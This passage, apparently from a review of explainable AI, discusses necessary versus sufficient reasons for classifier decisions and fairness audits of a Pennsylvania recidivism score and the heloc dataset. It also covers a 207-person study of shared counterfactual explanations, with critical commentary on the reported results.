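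A classifier can also exclude people by a combination of attributes. Lawless and colleagues examined a scoring system from Pennsylvania that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. It uses 37 features, including age and gender, and rates people as low-risk if they score under 5 points. By holding age and gender fixed and letting the criminal record vary freely, the researchers found two groups that can never get a low-risk rating, one of which is men aged 21 to 25.

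The core of "low-risk" could easily fail to show that no man aged 21–25 can get this rating. If a man of another age can get it, "female" is not core, and if people from two age groups can get it, no age group is core. A set of two literals, {male, age 21–25}, expresses the exclusion instead. There can be many such sets. On three other datasets, each with fewer than 50 features, the researchers found 100 before they stopped looking.

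The Pennsylvania audit needed only the scoring rules, not records of real offenders. Records can mislead an auditor. In a test on heloc, Lawless and colleagues defined 155 groups by characteristics that people cannot change, and asked whether everyone who could belong to each group had recourse. This was true of 54.2% of the groups, but checking only the people in the training data gave a figure of 91.6%, and checking 100 random possible members of each group gave 66.5%.

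When the core contains no protected attribute, an auditor needs a more sensitive test. Huang and colleagues ask whether a protected attribute appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason for a decision. They prove that this question is NP-hard for monotone models, although it is easy to check whether the attribute appears in every minimal sufficient reason.

To check the whole classifier, the auditor can search for two files that differ only in the protected feature but get different labels. If there are none, the feature never affects the label. Bassan and colleagues say protected features should be redundant in this sense. They find that, for neural networks, checking redundancy is in theory easier for the whole classifier than for a single decision.

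### The case for necessary reasons

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better than sufficient reasons for a different class. They ran no user study, but rely on earlier cognitive research which found that people prefer short explanations. A necessary reason covers every alternative value, so "if it had not been hot" replaces both "if it had been mild" and "if it had been freezing". They add that there are fewer necessary reasons, and that global ones are shorter because a single core literal is a complete explanation.

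Their example overstates the difference in number. For a trip to the beach, they count one global necessary reason and eight sets that rule the beach out. Six of the eight are complete instances, and only {mild} and {freezing} are minimal, so the fair comparison is one necessary reason to two minimal sets. Without a similar restriction, there can be many necessary reasons too, since every non-empty subset of the core is a necessary reason. For yes/no features, covering every alternative value does not reduce the count, because each feature has only one alternative.

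A large number of possible explanations also matters less if a program can pick a good one. Lim, Prade and Richard (2025), in *Ranking counterfactual explanations*, explain a case by comparing it with recorded cases that have a different label. They prefer explanations with the fewest changes, then those whose changes apply most generally. This left a single best explanation in over 80% of cases across 12 datasets. But a short explanation is not necessarily useful. In the paper's example, one of the two shortest explanations for a young man's medium risk score requires changing his sex and race, and the other requires changing his sex and age.

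We can also compare explanations by how many decisions a reader can predict from them. Someone who knows that E=1 is necessary for Admit can predict that all 8 applicants who failed the exam will be denied. Someone who knows that {E=1, G=1} is sufficient can predict only 4 admissions, and someone who knows all three minimal sufficient reasons can predict 7. But in practice a core literal may help predict few decisions. If nearly everyone who applies has passed the exam, knowing that a pass is necessary hardly helps to predict who gets in.

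### Experiments with shared explanations

A core explanation is the same for every member of a class, and researchers have some evidence on how people respond to shared explanations. The idea of testing shared explanations came from focus groups with dairy farmers, who used a program that predicts illness in cows. The farmers said that one explanation for several similar cows would reveal more about patterns in the herd than a separate one for each.

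Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested this with 207 people and a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the classifier's answer for 40 people, and after each guess saw the answer and an explanation. They then guessed its answers for 40 new people without help. One group saw explanations made separately for each person, such as "if Mary had worked 62 hours per week". A second group saw explanations that used the same values for five similar people, such as 50 hours per week. A third group saw these shared explanations with a note that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

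| Explanations | Correct answers in the test | Confidence (1 to 5) | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate | 81.6% | 3.96 | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| shared | 83.9% | 3.94 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| shared, with note | 83.2% | 4.05 | 28.5 | 25.9 |

In the main comparison, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the four measures. A further test found a significant trend in the order the researchers had predicted, with separate explanations lowest and shared explanations with a note highest. Warren and colleagues conclude that shared explanations bring "modest but definite improvements". "Definite" seems too strong, since average accuracy was slightly lower with the note than without it, and people were less satisfied with shared explanations than with separate ones unless they also saw the note. Participants were already right about 80% of the time during training, which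 left little room to improve.

The experiment also did not compare necessary with sufficient reasons. Working 50 hours a week was part of a change that would raise the predicted income of five similar people, but others could reach the higher income class without it. The results are therefore evidence about whether giving several people the same explanation helps, but not about whether that explanation should state a necessary condition.

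There is little evidence of any kind in this field. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 review which found that researchers had tested only about 7% of counterfactual methods directly with users. They also describe a study closer to the auditor's task, in which 21 people looked for bias in a model using rules that summarised what different groups would have to change. The rules appeared to help, but it is unclear whether the differences were statistically significant.
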